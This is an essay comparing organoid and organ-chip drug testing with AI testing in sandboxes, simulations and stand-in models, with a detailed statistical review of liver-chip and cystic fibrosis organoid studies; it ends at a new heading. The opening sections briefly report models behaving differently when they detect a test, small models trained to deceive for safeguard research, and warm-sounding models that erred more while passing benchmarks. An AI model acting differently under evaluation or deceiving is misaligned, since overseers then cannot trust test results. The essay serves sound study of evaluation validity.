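# Organoid drug testing as a precedent for testing AI systems in proxy environments

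## Proxy tests in medicine and in AI, and what it means to validate one

A proxy test uses a stand-in for the thing one wants to know about. Medicine has long depended on such tests. Before giving a new drug to people, researchers test it in animals, in cells in a dish and, increasingly, in organoids, which are small three-dimensional tissues grown from stem cells or patient tissue that reproduce part of an organ's structure and function. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also use proxies. They test a new model on a sealed-off computer with invented tasks and users, or they experiment on a small model because experimenting on the large one is too expensive or risky.

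Proxy tests in medicine and AI are cheaper and safer than tests on the real target, which is a patient or an AI system in everyday use. Researchers in both fields need to know when a proxy result justifies a decision about the target. A proxy result transfers if it also holds in the target.

Animal tests sometimes fail to predict harm in people. *When can organoids help pharma make the leap* (Buntz, 2026) describes the case of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that showed no sign of liver trouble in toxicology studies in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. When 15 people took it in a trial, seven developed acute liver failure and five died. Buntz cautions that a weak animal model does not make a human-tissue model decisive, and that what matters is where human-tissue models predict well enough to change a decision. That question is narrower than whether an organoid resembles an organ, and resemblance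 alone won't answer it.

### Organoids and organs-on-a-chip

Researchers grow organoids from stem cells, which they commonly get in one of two ways. Some adult tissues contain stem cells, so a small sample of gut or tumour is enough. Researchers can also take ordinary cells, such as skin cells, and reset them to an embryo-like state from which they can become almost any cell type.

The gut is the classic example of growing organoids from tissue. *From Primary Cells to Organoids* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for mouse intestine. The researcher isolates crypts, the tiny pits in the gut lining where the stem cells sit, breaks them into small clusters and places these in a gel. The gel is typically Matrigel, a natural protein mixture that imitates the material around cells in the body. A liquid medium supplies growth factors, the signalling proteins that keep the stem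 cells dividing. The cells then arrange themselves into pits and finger-like projections much like those of a real gut. Brain organoids are instead grown from reprogrammed cells, which first clump into balls. The researcher adds molecules that block certain signals to steer the cells towards nerve tissue.

An organoid is a piece of an organ without the rest of the body. Most organoids have no working blood vessels, so nutrients have to seep in from outside, and the core of a large one dies. They usually lack immune cells, and the review *A Review on New Frontiers in Drug-Drug Interaction Predictions and Safety Evaluations* lists this as one reason they cannot accurately mimic drug responses in the body. Deng and colleagues note that organoids often stop developing at a stage resembling fetal tissue, and that their size, shape and cell composition vary within and between batches, partly because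 the gel varies.

Organoids also lack the body's other organs, which may be the largest gap for drug testing. When a patient swallows a pill, the gut absorbs some of the drug, the liver converts part of it into other substances, and the kidneys clear some of it. The diseased tissue receives only what is left. In a dish, the experimenter applies a chosen concentration directly to the cells, so a drug can work well there at a concentration it would never reach in a patient.

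An organ-on-a-chip addresses some of these gaps. It is a small device that imitates an organ by passing fluid through narrow channels lined with living human cells. Buntz describes a lung chip about the size of a memory stick that reproduces breathing motions and the boundary between air and blood. Designers set the physical conditions to specific values. In one liver chip that Deng and colleagues cite, the drag of the fluid on the cells rises from 0.1 to 1.15 dynes per square centimetre over the first two hours, to match the liver's heavy blood flow.

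Organoids organise themselves and so capture more of a tissue's natural variety of cells, while chips supply flow and mechanical force but usually hold cells that engineers selected and positioned. *From monolayer to organoids and multi-organ microphysiological systems* sets out this contrast in detail. A chip is therefore not an organoid in the strict sense, although researchers now combine the two, as *Organoids-on-a-Chip* documents. A chip's material can also absorb the drug, so that the cells receive less than the experimenter thinks. Deng and colleagues warn against assuming that a more elaborate device gives better predictions until its results have been compared directly with what happens in the body.

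### Models, systems and the places where developers test them

A bare AI model is a trained network that takes in text or images and produces an output. People rarely use one on its own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications.

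A deployed system is the model and everything around it in use. That includes the developer's standing instructions, the tools the model can use, filters that block harmful requests or answers, and "scaffolding", which is software that lets the model plan and act over many steps. It also includes the users, who decide what the model is asked. Changing any of these can change what the system does, even if the model stays the same.

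Developers test models in several kinds of proxy environments. One is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment where a model's actions take effect without reaching the outside world. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, publishes testing software called Inspect. Its manual page, *Sandboxing*, gives typical uses, such as running code the model has written or setting up a small network of machines for a hacking test. In AISI's design, the model runs outside the sandbox, and Inspect passes the model's commands into it.

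A simulated environment has invented contents, such as a fictional company's email or a second AI model playing a customer. Whether an environment is simulated is separate from whether it is isolated. A sandbox is isolated but can contain real software, and a simulation can replace software entirely by having another model write what a tool would have returned.

A stand-in model is a smaller, simplified or specially trained model that researchers study to learn about another model. For instance, they might train a small model to deceive, then test whether a proposed safety method stops the deception.

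### Two ways to draw the comparison

An organoid test tries a real drug on a substitute for the body. To compare this with an AI test, we have to decide what corresponds to the drug. There are two sensible answers, and each raises different concerns.

The drug can be matched to the AI model and the organoid to the sandbox. We can call this *substituted surroundings*. The thing being tested is real, so when results fail to transfer, the cause is something the surroundings left out or got wrong. Most of the AI cases are of this kind. OpenAI's deployment simulation, for example, forecasts how an unreleased model will behave after release by replaying past user conversations with it. Tests of AI agents with simulated tools or in simulated homes also belong here, as do tests of a model alone when people will be using it, since the missing users are part of the surroundings.

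The comparison is weak in one respect, because a model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug molecule cannot do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This problem also belongs under substituted surroundings, because a model recognizes a test by how its setting differs from the real one.

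The other answer, *substituted subject*, is that the organoid corresponds to a stand-in model and the drug to a training method or safeguard. Researchers apply the real method or safeguard to a model that nobody plans to deploy, as in research on smaller and specially trained models. Futurism, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, similarly compares a network built by the AI company Anthropic to organoids. Anthropic built the network because its inner workings are easier to analyse than those of a regular language model.

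Making the test more realistic helps much less when the subject is a substitute. A small model may lack an ability that the large one has, just as a fetal-like organoid lacks the functions of adult tissue. If a safeguard fails only against models with that ability, even careful tests on the small model will not reveal the failure. Some experiments use both a toy model and a toy setting, so applying their results to the deployed system requires extrapolating from both.

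### Scoring a proxy test

Researchers measure how well a proxy test works by running it on a reference set of cases whose real outcomes they already know. A case may be a drug, a patient or a past AI model. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory tries an organoid test for liver damage on 40 drugs that doctors have prescribed for years, 20 of which injure the liver.

| | Harmful in patients | Harmless in patients | Total |
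|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the drug | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Test does not flag the drug | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the test flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. (Buntz reports that a real liver chip, tested against 27 drugs, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 100%.) Lowering the threshold for flagging a drug raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the test catches more harmful drugs and also raises more false alarms.

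The four drugs at the lower left are false clearances, meaning each passed in the proxy and then failed in the target. Animal tests falsely cleared fialuridine. AI tests can produce false clearances too. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models trained to sound warm, which became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well as their more reliable counterparts on benchmarks, the field's standard sets of test questions.

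Some tests look for benefit instead of harm, by predicting whether a patient's tumour will respond to a drug. Their sensitivity is the share of true responders they identify. A false clearance in these tests is a drug that worked in the dish but did nothing for the patient, so it lowers specificity, whereas in a test for harm a false clearance lowers sensitivity.

Any such table has two limitations. First, a small reference set gives only rough estimates. With 16 hits out of 20, a standard 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 58% to 92%. Second, the share of harmful drugs in the set affects how often a flag or a pass is wrong. Half of the drugs in the table are harmful, which is convenient for scoring, but the share may be very different among the drugs a company tests next. If 50 of 1,000 new drugs are harmful and the sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the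 test flags 40 harmful drugs and 95 harmless ones, so about 70% of its alarms are false. It clears the other 865 drugs, including ten harmful ones. Whether ten is tolerable depends on how bad the harm is and what happens to a drug after it passes.

This is why a test can be validated only for a particular use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go into human trials, asks developers to begin by stating a context of use, meaning the decision, population and conditions for which someone may rely on the result. The FDA's *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026), a draft guidance on non-animal tests, gives examples such as choosing a dose or deciding how closely to monitor trial participants. Validation means showing that a method is accurate, reliable and relevant for one such context. Qualification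 is a further step, in which the regulator itself finds that a tool can be relied on for a stated context across many drug programmes. Building a test without first settling its use can waste a lot of money. Warren Casey of the US National Institutes of Health, whom Buntz quotes, says the field has spent "millions and millions of dollars" on tests that nobody was using, because developers built them before finding out what regulators would accept.

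An AI developer could state a context of use just as precisely. For example, the developer could use a test to decide whether to release a given model, with given filters and no web access, to adult users of a chat product, and release it only if a certain failure appears in fewer than five of every 100,000 conversations. A pass would then not count as evidence for releasing the same model with web access.

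That example requires a rate, but many proxy tests supply only a ranking. Suppose a developer forecasts three kinds of failure at 1, 2 and 4 per 100,000 conversations, and after release they occur at 10, 20 and 40. The forecasts rank the failures correctly and correlate perfectly with the outcomes, but each is too low by a factor of ten. The ranking is enough to decide which failure to fix first, but a developer who promised to keep every kind below 5 per 100,000 has released a model that exceeds the limit eightfold on one of them. A test can also get the rate right without ranking individuals correctly. If 30% of patients respond to a drug, a test that picks out 30% of them at random gets the rate exactly right but is no use to any individual patient.

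Reference sets also rely on outcomes that are already known. *A framework for establishing scientific confidence in new approach methodologies* (van der Zalm, Barroso and colleagues, 2022) adopts an international definition under which reference chemicals should represent the classes the test will be used on and cover the whole range of responses, from strong to weak to none. Almost any test would look better than it is if the set contained only well-known poisons and harmless vitamins, or if researchers picked the threshold after seeing which drugs were harmful. Because of this second risk, Deng and colleagues hold that measuring an organoid's properties becomes validation only when researchers judge the results against criteria they set in advance.

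The stricter check is a forecast, in which researchers write down what the proxy predicts, wait, and compare the prediction with the outcome. This is closer to how a proxy test is used, because nobody has yet seen how an unreleased model behaves after release. A proxy's good score on past releases supports a prediction about a new model only to the extent that the model, its users and its tools resemble the earlier ones. Even with forecasts, a company that drops a drug after a bad organoid result never learns whether the alarm was false, and neither does a developer who retrains a model after a bad sandbox result.

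## Liver chips and liver organoids: predicting drug-induced liver injury

The liver breaks down most of the drugs people swallow, and some of those drugs damage it, which is called drug-induced liver injury. Matsui and Shinozawa (2021), in *Human Organoids for Predictive Toxicology Research and Drug Development*, cite an estimate that animal studies predict only 40 to 50% of the liver toxicity seen in patients, because species differ. Many drugs have therefore passed animal studies and then injured people, which makes them good candidates for a reference set.

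### How fialuridine got through

Fialuridine, the hepatitis B drug that killed five of 15 trial participants after it had appeared safe in four animal species, took weeks to cause severe symptoms. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), the previous trial had given patients the drug for 28 days, and the fatal one was planned to last 24 weeks. For the first eight weeks, the side effects were fairly mild and the amount of virus in patients' blood fell steeply. Severe symptoms began after the ninth week. Seven patients kept getting worse after they stopped taking the drug, and the two who survived probably did so only because they received liver transplants.

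The usual warning sign of liver damage was also hard to interpret. Damaged liver cells leak enzymes into the blood, so doctors normally worry when enzyme levels rise. In hepatitis B, though, the levels often rise when a treatment is working, and investigators in earlier fialuridine trials took such rises as a good sign. In the patients who fell gravely ill in 1993, enzyme levels hardly rose.

The Institute of Medicine committee knew of no laboratory or animal test available at the time that would have given warning. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued instead that the animal data did show toxicity, that people had misread them, and that heeding them would have prevented every death. But a separate NIH review found no earlier evidence of liver toxicity, and the committee agreed. Later work also points to species differences. Medical News Today describes a study which concluded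 that a trial in chimeric mice, whose livers contain human cells, could have averted the deaths.

### Testing 27 drugs on 870 chips

*Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a chip lined with human liver cells would have caught drugs like this one. The chip is a commercial device made by the Boston company Emulate. It has two narrow channels separated by a porous membrane. The upper channel holds hepatocytes, the cells that do most of the liver's chemical work. The lower channel holds three supporting types: cells that line the liver's small blood vessels, Kupffer cells (the liver's resident immune cells) and stellate cells, which produce scar tissue after an injury.

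The researchers ran 870 chips in 20 weeks, using hepatocytes from three human donors. One team prepared the drug solutions and labelled them with codes, so the people who dosed the chips and analysed the results did not know the drug or its concentration.

For each drug, the researchers looked up the peak blood concentration in people taking a normal dose, then exposed the chips for eight days to concentrations from a tenth of that level to 1,000 times it. The higher doses presumably give a short test some chance of catching a harm that takes weeks to appear in a person. The researchers watched for three signs of injury: a fall in albumin, a blood protein that healthy hepatocytes make; a rise in ALT, one of the enzymes that doctors measure; and damage visible under the microscope. Albumin was usually the first to change.

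The IQ consortium, an outside group of drug companies, had chosen most of the drugs. Its published guidelines for liver models of this kind call for seven matched pairs, each with a drug that injures livers and a close chemical relative that is harmless or much less harmful. This comparison is demanding because a test that merely reacts to a certain type of molecule would flag both drugs.

Ewart and colleagues report that in all seven pairs the toxic drug did damage at a lower multiple of the patient's level than its relative. Some gaps were wide. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, halved albumin production at 24 times the patient's level in one donor's cells, while its milder relative pioglitazone needed 277 times. The result for the antibiotics trovafloxacin and levofloxacin is much weaker because levofloxacin would not dissolve at high concentrations, so the chips received at most 15 to 45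 times the patient's level, depending on the donor. In two of the three donors, trovafloxacin caused injury only above the highest level tested for levofloxacin, so only the third donor's cells show a real difference.

The chip detected the toxicity of fialuridine, one of the drugs in the set. In one donor's cells, albumin production halved at less than a tenth of the drug level in patients. ALT did not rise even at 300 times the level in patients, which fits the 1993 cases, where liver enzymes changed little. The chip's response is perhaps stronger than expected, given that the patients took full doses for eight weeks before they became seriously ill.

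The guidelines list six more harmful drugs. The researchers left out one, pemoline, because it harms the liver through an immune reaction that the chip might need additional immune cells to reproduce. They could not buy a second, so they replaced it with a similar drug. They then added eight drugs of their own choosing that had passed animal studies but later injured patients, which brought the total to 27.

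Leaving out pemoline was reasonable, but it removed a case that the chip would probably have missed. Rare immune reactions are an important kind of liver injury that standard laboratory tests do not reproduce, and the chip's score is weak evidence about drugs that cause them. Drug Target Review's *Stem cell liver model reproduces rare immune drug reactions* describes a newer platform that combines liver organoids with immune cells to reproduce these reactions.

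### Why the sensitivity is 77%, 80% or 87%

For each drug, Ewart and colleagues divided the lowest concentration at which any sign of injury appeared by the peak concentration in patients. A small ratio means that the drug injures cells at a concentration close to what a patient would have. They classified a drug as toxic if its ratio fell below a cut-off.

Their first analysis used a cut-off of 50, taken from earlier work on spheroids, which are simple balls of liver cells. The chip flagged 12 of the 15 toxic drugs tested on cells from two donors, a sensitivity of 80%. It missed levofloxacin, tacrine and the HIV drug stavudine.

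The second analysis corrected for protein binding. In the blood, much of a drug sticks to proteins, and only the free remainder acts on cells. The liquid in a chip contains far less protein. The first analysis had divided the free concentration in the chip by the total concentration in patients, which is not a like-for-like comparison. For example, about 93% of the asthma drug zileuton is bound in the blood, so it injured one donor's cells at 210 times the free level in patients but only about 15 times the total level.

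Comparing free concentrations with free concentrations makes the ratios larger, so the researchers needed a new cut-off. They chose 375 "to maximize sensitivity while avoiding false positives". The chip now also detected stavudine, bringing its total to 13 out of 15 drugs, or 87%.

The paper's abstract gives the 87% figure for all 27 drugs. Emulate's own summary of the study is clearer, giving 77% for all 27 drugs tested on cells from one donor and 87% for the 18 drugs tested on cells from two. The table below gives the paper's counts and the lower limits for specificity calculated from them.

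| Analysis | Drugs | Toxic drugs flagged | Sensitivity | Harmless drugs cleared | Lower 95% limit for specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One donor, uncorrected | 27 | 16 of 22 | 73% | 5 of 5 | 48% |
| Two donors, uncorrected | 18 | 12 of 15 | 80% | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| One donor, corrected | 27 | 17 of 22 | 77% | 5 of 5 | 48% |
| Two donors, corrected | 18 | 13 of 15 | 87% | 3 of 3 | 29% |

Part of the increase from 77% to 87% may come from adding a second donor. But the two-donor set also has nine fewer drugs, and at least two of those nine, beta-estradiol and chlorpheniramine, had shown no injury at any concentration tested.

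With two donors, the analysis uses the result from whichever donor's cells reacted at the lower concentration, so one sensitive donor is enough to flag a drug. A second donor can therefore add correct detections and false alarms but can't remove either. If each donor's cells correctly cleared 90% of harmless drugs, and their errors were independent, the pair would clear only 81%. Three harmless drugs are far too few to detect a drop of that size.

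The 80% is probably the better guide to how the chip would do on new drugs, because its cut-off came from outside the data. There is still a good case for the correction, because it follows from basic pharmacology and brought the chip's ranking of the drugs closer to an established scale of how severely they injure patients. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.43 to 0.78. But no one has yet tested the cut-off of 375 on a new set of drugs. The 87% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 61.5% to 96%.

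Some of the labels are also debatable. Levofloxacin is the safer drug in its matched pair, but the sensitivity figures count it as a toxic drug that the chip missed. Its reported rate of liver injury is below one in a million people, and Ewart and colleagues suggest that the chip's negative result may have been correct. Pioglitazone is also labeled both ways, but the chip flagged it. The toxic group also includes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that millions of people take, and a company that dropped every flagged drug would have dropped it.

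The chip's advantage over spheroids depends partly on which drugs are counted. Spheroids detected 42% of the toxic drugs for which results existed, about half the chip's figure. But the paper's drug list marks all eight of the added drugs as ones that spheroids had already missed. Without those eight, spheroids detect 8 of 11, or 73%. The chip still does better, detecting 10 of the 11 and missing only levofloxacin, but the gap is much smaller.

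Animal tests are at a similar disadvantage, because every toxic drug in the set had passed them. Choosing drugs this way makes sense if companies will use the chip after animal tests, to catch toxic drugs that those tests missed. But to show that the chip could replace animal tests, the set would also need drugs that animal tests correctly stopped, because the chip might miss some of those.

### What five harmless drugs can prove

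The study's specificity of 100% rests on less evidence than its sensitivity. Only five of the 27 drugs counted as harmless, and three of those were among the 18 tested on two donors. The paper gives confidence intervals for sensitivity but not for specificity.

An exact interval is easy to calculate when a test has made no mistakes. Suppose the chip clears a share *p* of harmless drugs. The chance that it clears five in a row is *p*⁵. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is the value of *p* at which a perfect run would happen 2.5% of the time. Solving *p*⁵ = 0.025 gives a lower limit of 0.48. With three drugs, solving *p*³ = 0.025 gives 0.29.

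A chip that correctly clears five harmless drugs out of five could still raise a false alarm on half of all harmless drugs. A chip with a true specificity of 85% would get a perfect score on five harmless drugs 44% of the time, and on three 61% of the time. Raising the lower confidence limit for specificity to 90% would require testing about 35 harmless drugs and clearing all of them.

The choice of cut-off adds to the doubt. The researchers picked 375 partly to avoid false positives, so the corrected analysis could hardly have produced any. The uncorrected analysis is more reassuring, because it also produced no false positives and its cut-off came from elsewhere. The five drugs were also not easy to classify, since all are closely related to drugs that injure the liver.

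Larger sets are feasible. The spheroid study *Prediction of Drug-Induced Hepatotoxicity Using Long-Term Stable Primary Hepatic 3D Spheroid Cultures* assembled 123 drugs, 53 of which had no link to liver injury that doctors could detect. However, researchers have not agreed on how many drugs a set should include. The review *The evolution of strategies to minimise the risk of human drug-induced liver injury* lists 1,383 possible reference compounds, calls testing them all extremely ambitious, and proposes that a consortium recommend a shared "gold standard" set. A shared set would let laboratories compare their methods directly, which is difficult while each study uses its own drugs.

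### What a flag would mean in practice

A drug company needs to know how likely a flagged compound is to be harmful. That probability depends on the chip's sensitivity, its specificity, and how common toxic drugs are among the candidates. Ewart and colleagues mistake the chip's 87% sensitivity for this probability when they write that a toxic signal indicates a "high (~87%) probability" of toxicity in humans.

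If 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs are toxic to the liver, the chip, at a sensitivity of 87%, flags 87 of them. If its specificity is 100%, every flagged drug is toxic. If its specificity is 85%, it also flags 135 of the 900 harmless drugs, and only 87 of the 222 flagged drugs, or 39%, are toxic. At 48%, the bottom of the interval for five drugs, about 16% of the flagged drugs are toxic. The study's data are compatible with all three specificities.

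This uncertainty about specificity matters much less when a drug passes. At 85% specificity, the chip clears 778 drugs, of which 13 are toxic, so the risk that a drug is toxic falls from 10% before testing to 1.7% after it passes. At 100% specificity, the risk falls to 1.4%. Both figures assume that the new drugs cause harm in ways the chip can detect.

How much the false alarms matter depends on when the company runs the test. Ewart and colleagues suggest using the chip when a project has narrowed its options to three to five compounds. A false alarm then may do little harm, because the team can move ahead with another compound. It does far more harm if the flagged drug is the only one that works. They also estimate that wide use of the chip would be worth about $3 billion a year to the industry. They calculated this by reducing the number of toxic drugs that enter clinical trials and keeping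 their other assumptions fixed, so the total doesn't account for good drugs abandoned after false alarms. The gain would be smaller if the chip's specificity were well below 100%.

### A larger screen with liver organoids

Shinozawa and colleagues (2021), in *High-Fidelity Drug-Induced Liver Injury Screen Using Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Organoids*, grew organoids from ten stem cell lines and tested 238 marketed drugs on them, each at four concentrations. They could test this many by using plates with 384 small wells. Like a real liver, the organoids move bile acids in one direction, through structures that resemble tiny bile ducts. The researchers could therefore look for drugs that block the flow of bile, as well as for dying cells and failing mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

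The screen had a sensitivity of 88.7% and a specificity of 88.9%. Its specificity was lower than the chip's 100%, but the evidence for it is better. Matsui and Shinozawa report that 32 of the 238 drugs were harmless controls. With that many controls, an observed specificity near 89% suggests a true value between the low 70s and the high 90s, well above the chip's lower bound of 48%.

The mix of drugs still makes the test look more reliable than it would be on a set with fewer toxic drugs. The other 206 drugs were known to injure the liver, so about 87% of the set was toxic, and about 98% of the drugs the test flagged would be toxic. If only 10% of candidates were toxic, about 47% of the drugs it flagged would be.

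The organoid screen also showed that bosentan, a drug that can block the flow of bile, did so in organoids carrying a particular variant of a gene for a drug-processing enzyme. Such a test might help identify which patients are at risk from a drug that most people tolerate, an ability that an overall sensitivity score does not measure.

Matsui and Shinozawa, who work at the drug company Takeda, note that the hepatocytes in liver organoids are immature, which matters when a drug becomes toxic only after the liver has processed it. They also call for comparisons between organoids and simpler cell cultures across a wide range of drugs, and for evidence that different laboratories get the same results.

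### The chip before the regulator

The most obvious objection to the chip study is that Emulate, which sells the device, ran it and employed most of the authors. The study did guard against bias by using coded samples, the consortium's criteria and two outside toxicologists who verified the data. Coding prevents researchers' hopes from influencing the measurements, but it doesn't protect decisions they make after learning which drugs are which, such as the choice of 375 as the cut-off. The study was also retrospective, since the effects of all 27 drugs on patients were already known. No one has reported a comparable trial in which the chip's predictions for new drugs came before the clinical results.

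On 9 September 2026, Emulate announced that it had submitted a full package to the FDA, seeking to qualify the chip as a tool for assessing liver injury. The company says that three independent laboratories obtained reproducible results with hepatocytes from three donors, and that results agreed when studies were repeated months apart. It also says that the chip consistently distinguished between similar compounds with different toxicity, and that the test works on a newer machine that runs up to 96 chips at once.

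If the data support this, they resolve one serious doubt about the 2022 results, whether they depended on a single laboratory. They do not establish how often the chip flags harmless drugs, since three laboratories can agree closely and all wrongly flag the same ones. Emulate's announcement does not include sensitivity, specificity or the number of harmless drugs tested. The claim about similar compounds is narrower and perhaps easier to support, because a team choosing between two related molecules only needs to know which is safer.

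Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) listed the chip's FDA qualification as still pending on 12 October 2026. Three weeks earlier, the agency had named organ chips in its regulations as one kind of nonclinical test, but that change did not qualify any particular chip.

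## Gut organoids in cystic fibrosis: a proxy close to the cause of the disease

Drugs can injure the liver in many ways, and a test for liver injury has to detect as many of them as possible. Cystic fibrosis, by contrast, has one root cause, a fault in the gene for a protein called CFTR, so researchers can measure the fault directly. CFTR forms a channel that lets chloride out of the cells lining the lungs, gut and several other organs, and water follows the chloride. If the channel is missing or stays shut, mucus becomes thick and sticky, blocks the airways and traps bacteria.

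Drugs called CFTR modulators partly repair the channel. Correctors help more of the protein reach the cell surface, while potentiators make the channels already there open more often. Which drug works depends on the patient's mutations. Scientists have described more than 2,000 mutations, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the clinical investigation of medicinal products* (2026), a draft for companies developing cystic fibrosis drugs. About 80% of patients have at least one copy of the most common mutation, F508del, and companies can run ordinary trials with them. Some other mutations are so rare that fewer than five people in the UK share them, as the Cystic Fibrosis Trust's *Results of innovative new trial for people with rare CF variants* points out. Researchers could learn very little from a trial with five people, so they have turned to organoids grown from the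 patients themselves.

### How the swelling test works

A doctor takes a small tissue sample from the patient's rectum. Researchers grow stem cells from the sample in a gel until they form hollow organoids. The CFTR channels sit on the side of each cell that normally faces the inside of the gut, and in an organoid that side faces the hollow centre. Laboratories can store the organoids and test new drugs on them years later.

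To run the test, researchers divide the organoids among small wells. In the protocol in *CFTR Functional Rescue and Heterogeneous Clinical Outcomes Following Elexacaftor/Tezacaftor/Ivacaftor Therapy*, they add correctors a day in advance, because the cells need time to move more of the protein to the surface. Then they add a potentiator together with forskolin, a chemical that activates CFTR by raising the level of a signalling molecule inside the cell. If the channel works, chloride flows into the hollow centre, water follows and the organoid swells. The researchers photograph it every ten minutes for an hour and measure how much it grows.

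Organoids from healthy people swell rapidly, while those from people with cystic fibrosis swell much less or not at all. A drug that repairs the channel increases swelling, so the difference between treated and untreated organoids from the same patient measures the drug's effect. Swelling also differs between people with the same mutation, as *Human Primary Epithelial Cell Models* notes, perhaps because their other genes affect how well the channel works.

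### Comparing organoids with patients

Dekkers, Berkers and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing responses to CFTR-modulating drugs using rectal organoids*, tested the potentiator ivacaftor and the corrector lumacaftor on organoids with a broad range of mutations. The organoid responses correlated with the published results of earlier clinical trials. The researchers then used the test to choose patients with rare mutations for treatment. Two people with the same rare combination of mutations improved on ivacaftor, as their organoid results had predicted. A third person, with a different combination, showed a limited response in organoids and in the clinic.

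Berkers, van Mourik and colleagues (2019), in *Rectal Organoids Enable Personalized Treatment of Cystic Fibrosis*, compared the organoids of 24 patients with each patient's own response to treatment, because a doctor can't tell from agreement with trial averages what to expect in one patient. Fifteen had a mutation known to respond to ivacaftor, and 13 of those first took genistein and curcumin, two food compounds with a weaker effect on the channel. The other nine had rare mutations and received ivacaftor, with or without lumacaftor, because of their organoid results. This gave 37 pairs of organoid and patient responses.

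The researchers measured patients' lung function and the concentration of chloride in their sweat. Lung function was the amount of air a patient could blow out in one second, as a percentage of the amount expected for a healthy person. Sweat chloride is high in people with cystic fibrosis and falls when CFTR starts to work.

| Comparison | Paired results | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Swelling and change in lung function | 21 | 0.61 |
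| Swelling and change in sweat chloride | 18 | −0.76 |
| Change in sweat chloride and change in lung function | 18 | −0.37 |

These figures cover patients whose lung function before treatment was 40% to 90% of the expected value. The negative signs are favorable because sweat chloride should fall as the organoids swell more and the lungs improve.

A correlation of 0.61 means that swelling accounts for about 37% (0.61 squared) of the variation in lung-function changes. With only 21 results, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.82. Flaws in the organoid test don't explain all of the remaining variation. The two clinical measures agreed so weakly with each other that the correlation between them could be due to chance, and Berkers and colleagues point out that lung function depends on much besides CFTR.

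The mix of treatments may also have made the test look better than it was. Many patients contributed one result from a weak treatment and another from a strong one, so even a test that could only distinguish ivacaftor from a food supplement would have produced some correlation.

Rodriguez Mier, Cuyx and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation between patient-derived intestinal organoids and clinical responses to CFTR modulators*, gave the organoid test a harder task by studying 60 people who all had two copies of F508del. Across the whole group, organoid responses matched improvements in sweat chloride and lung function. But the researchers found no clear difference in clinical outcomes between the 15 people whose organoids responded most and the 15 whose organoids responded least. Groups of 15 could easily hide a moderate difference. Even so, the result suggests that swelling is a better indicator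 of whether a modulator works than of how much a particular person will gain.

### Choosing a cut-off

Doctors must decide whether or not to prescribe a drug, so Berkers and colleagues also looked for a cut-off. They counted a patient as a responder if lung function rose by more than 5 percentage points and sweat chloride fell by more than 20 millimoles per litre. The best cut-off selected 80% of responders and no non-responders.

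The reported percentages fit ten responders and eight non-responders. The test therefore identified eight of the ten responders and correctly ruled out all eight non-responders. As with the liver chip, perfect specificity on so few cases is weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for eight out of eight extends down to 63%.

The researchers had also chosen the cut-off on the same data they used to score it. To correct for the resulting bias, they repeatedly set the cut-off with one result left out and then tried it on that result. Sensitivity fell to 70%, while specificity stayed at 100%. This check is useful, but testing the cut-off on a new group of patients would be a better one.

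A more lenient cut-off would have found every responder, but only 77% of the people it selected would have benefited (ten of 13, on the same counts). For someone with a rare mutation and no other treatment, the lenient cut-off may well be the better choice, because missing a drug that works could shorten that person's life by years, whereas a drug that fails can be stopped after a few weeks. The case for it would be weaker if the drug were dangerous.

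### The CHOICES trial

The patients with rare mutations in the 2019 study generally did well. Among the seven with lung-function results, the median gain was 10%. But patients were selected for treatment based on their organoid results, so the study could show little about how people with poor organoid results would have responded.

HIT-CF Europe, a research programme funded by the European Union, designed a trial to test whether organodrug responses could predict how patients would respond. About 500 people with rare mutations gave rectal tissue, and researchers tested new drugs on organoids grown from it. The trial, CHOICES, then tested a combination of three of these drugs, dirocaftor, posenacaftor and nesolicaftor, in patients. HIT-CF Europe (2024) planned to enrol 26 people whose organoids had responded strongly and 26 picked at random, whose organoids had responded to varying degrees.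 The trial needed the random group because, if only strong responders had been treated and most had improved, the combination might simply have been one that helps everyone.

Each participant took the drugs for eight weeks and a placebo for eight weeks, in random order, with an eight-week break in between. Neither participants nor investigators knew which treatment came first, and participants didn't know how their organoids had responded.

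Getting to this point was slow. The drugs changed owners, from Proteostasis Therapeutics to Fair Therapeutics, and regulators rejected the first application to run the trial. Only 41 people took part instead of 52. The programme also screened the drug ELX-02, but its maker paused its development for cystic fibrosis, so nobody could check those organoid results in a trial.

The CHOICES forecast was correct, at least in direction. UMC Utrecht, the hospital that coordinated the programme, announced in *European recognition for research benefiting patients with rare forms of CF* that the clinical effect was "strongly related" to the organoid response. Changes in lung function ranged from −12% to +22%. *Personalised care for cystic fibrosis patients*, a summary from the EU's research information service, CORDIS, also describes a clear relationship between laboratory and clinical results.

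The forecast's accuracy is harder to judge. The hospital's announcement gives no correlation coefficient and no separate results for the strong responders and the random group. Outcomes varied widely, so there were real differences to predict, but that variation doesn't show how often the organoid-based predictions were correct. The organisations reporting the success also have a stake in it, since CORDIS describes Fair Therapeutics as a spin-off from the project.

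### Approving ivacaftor on evidence from rat cells

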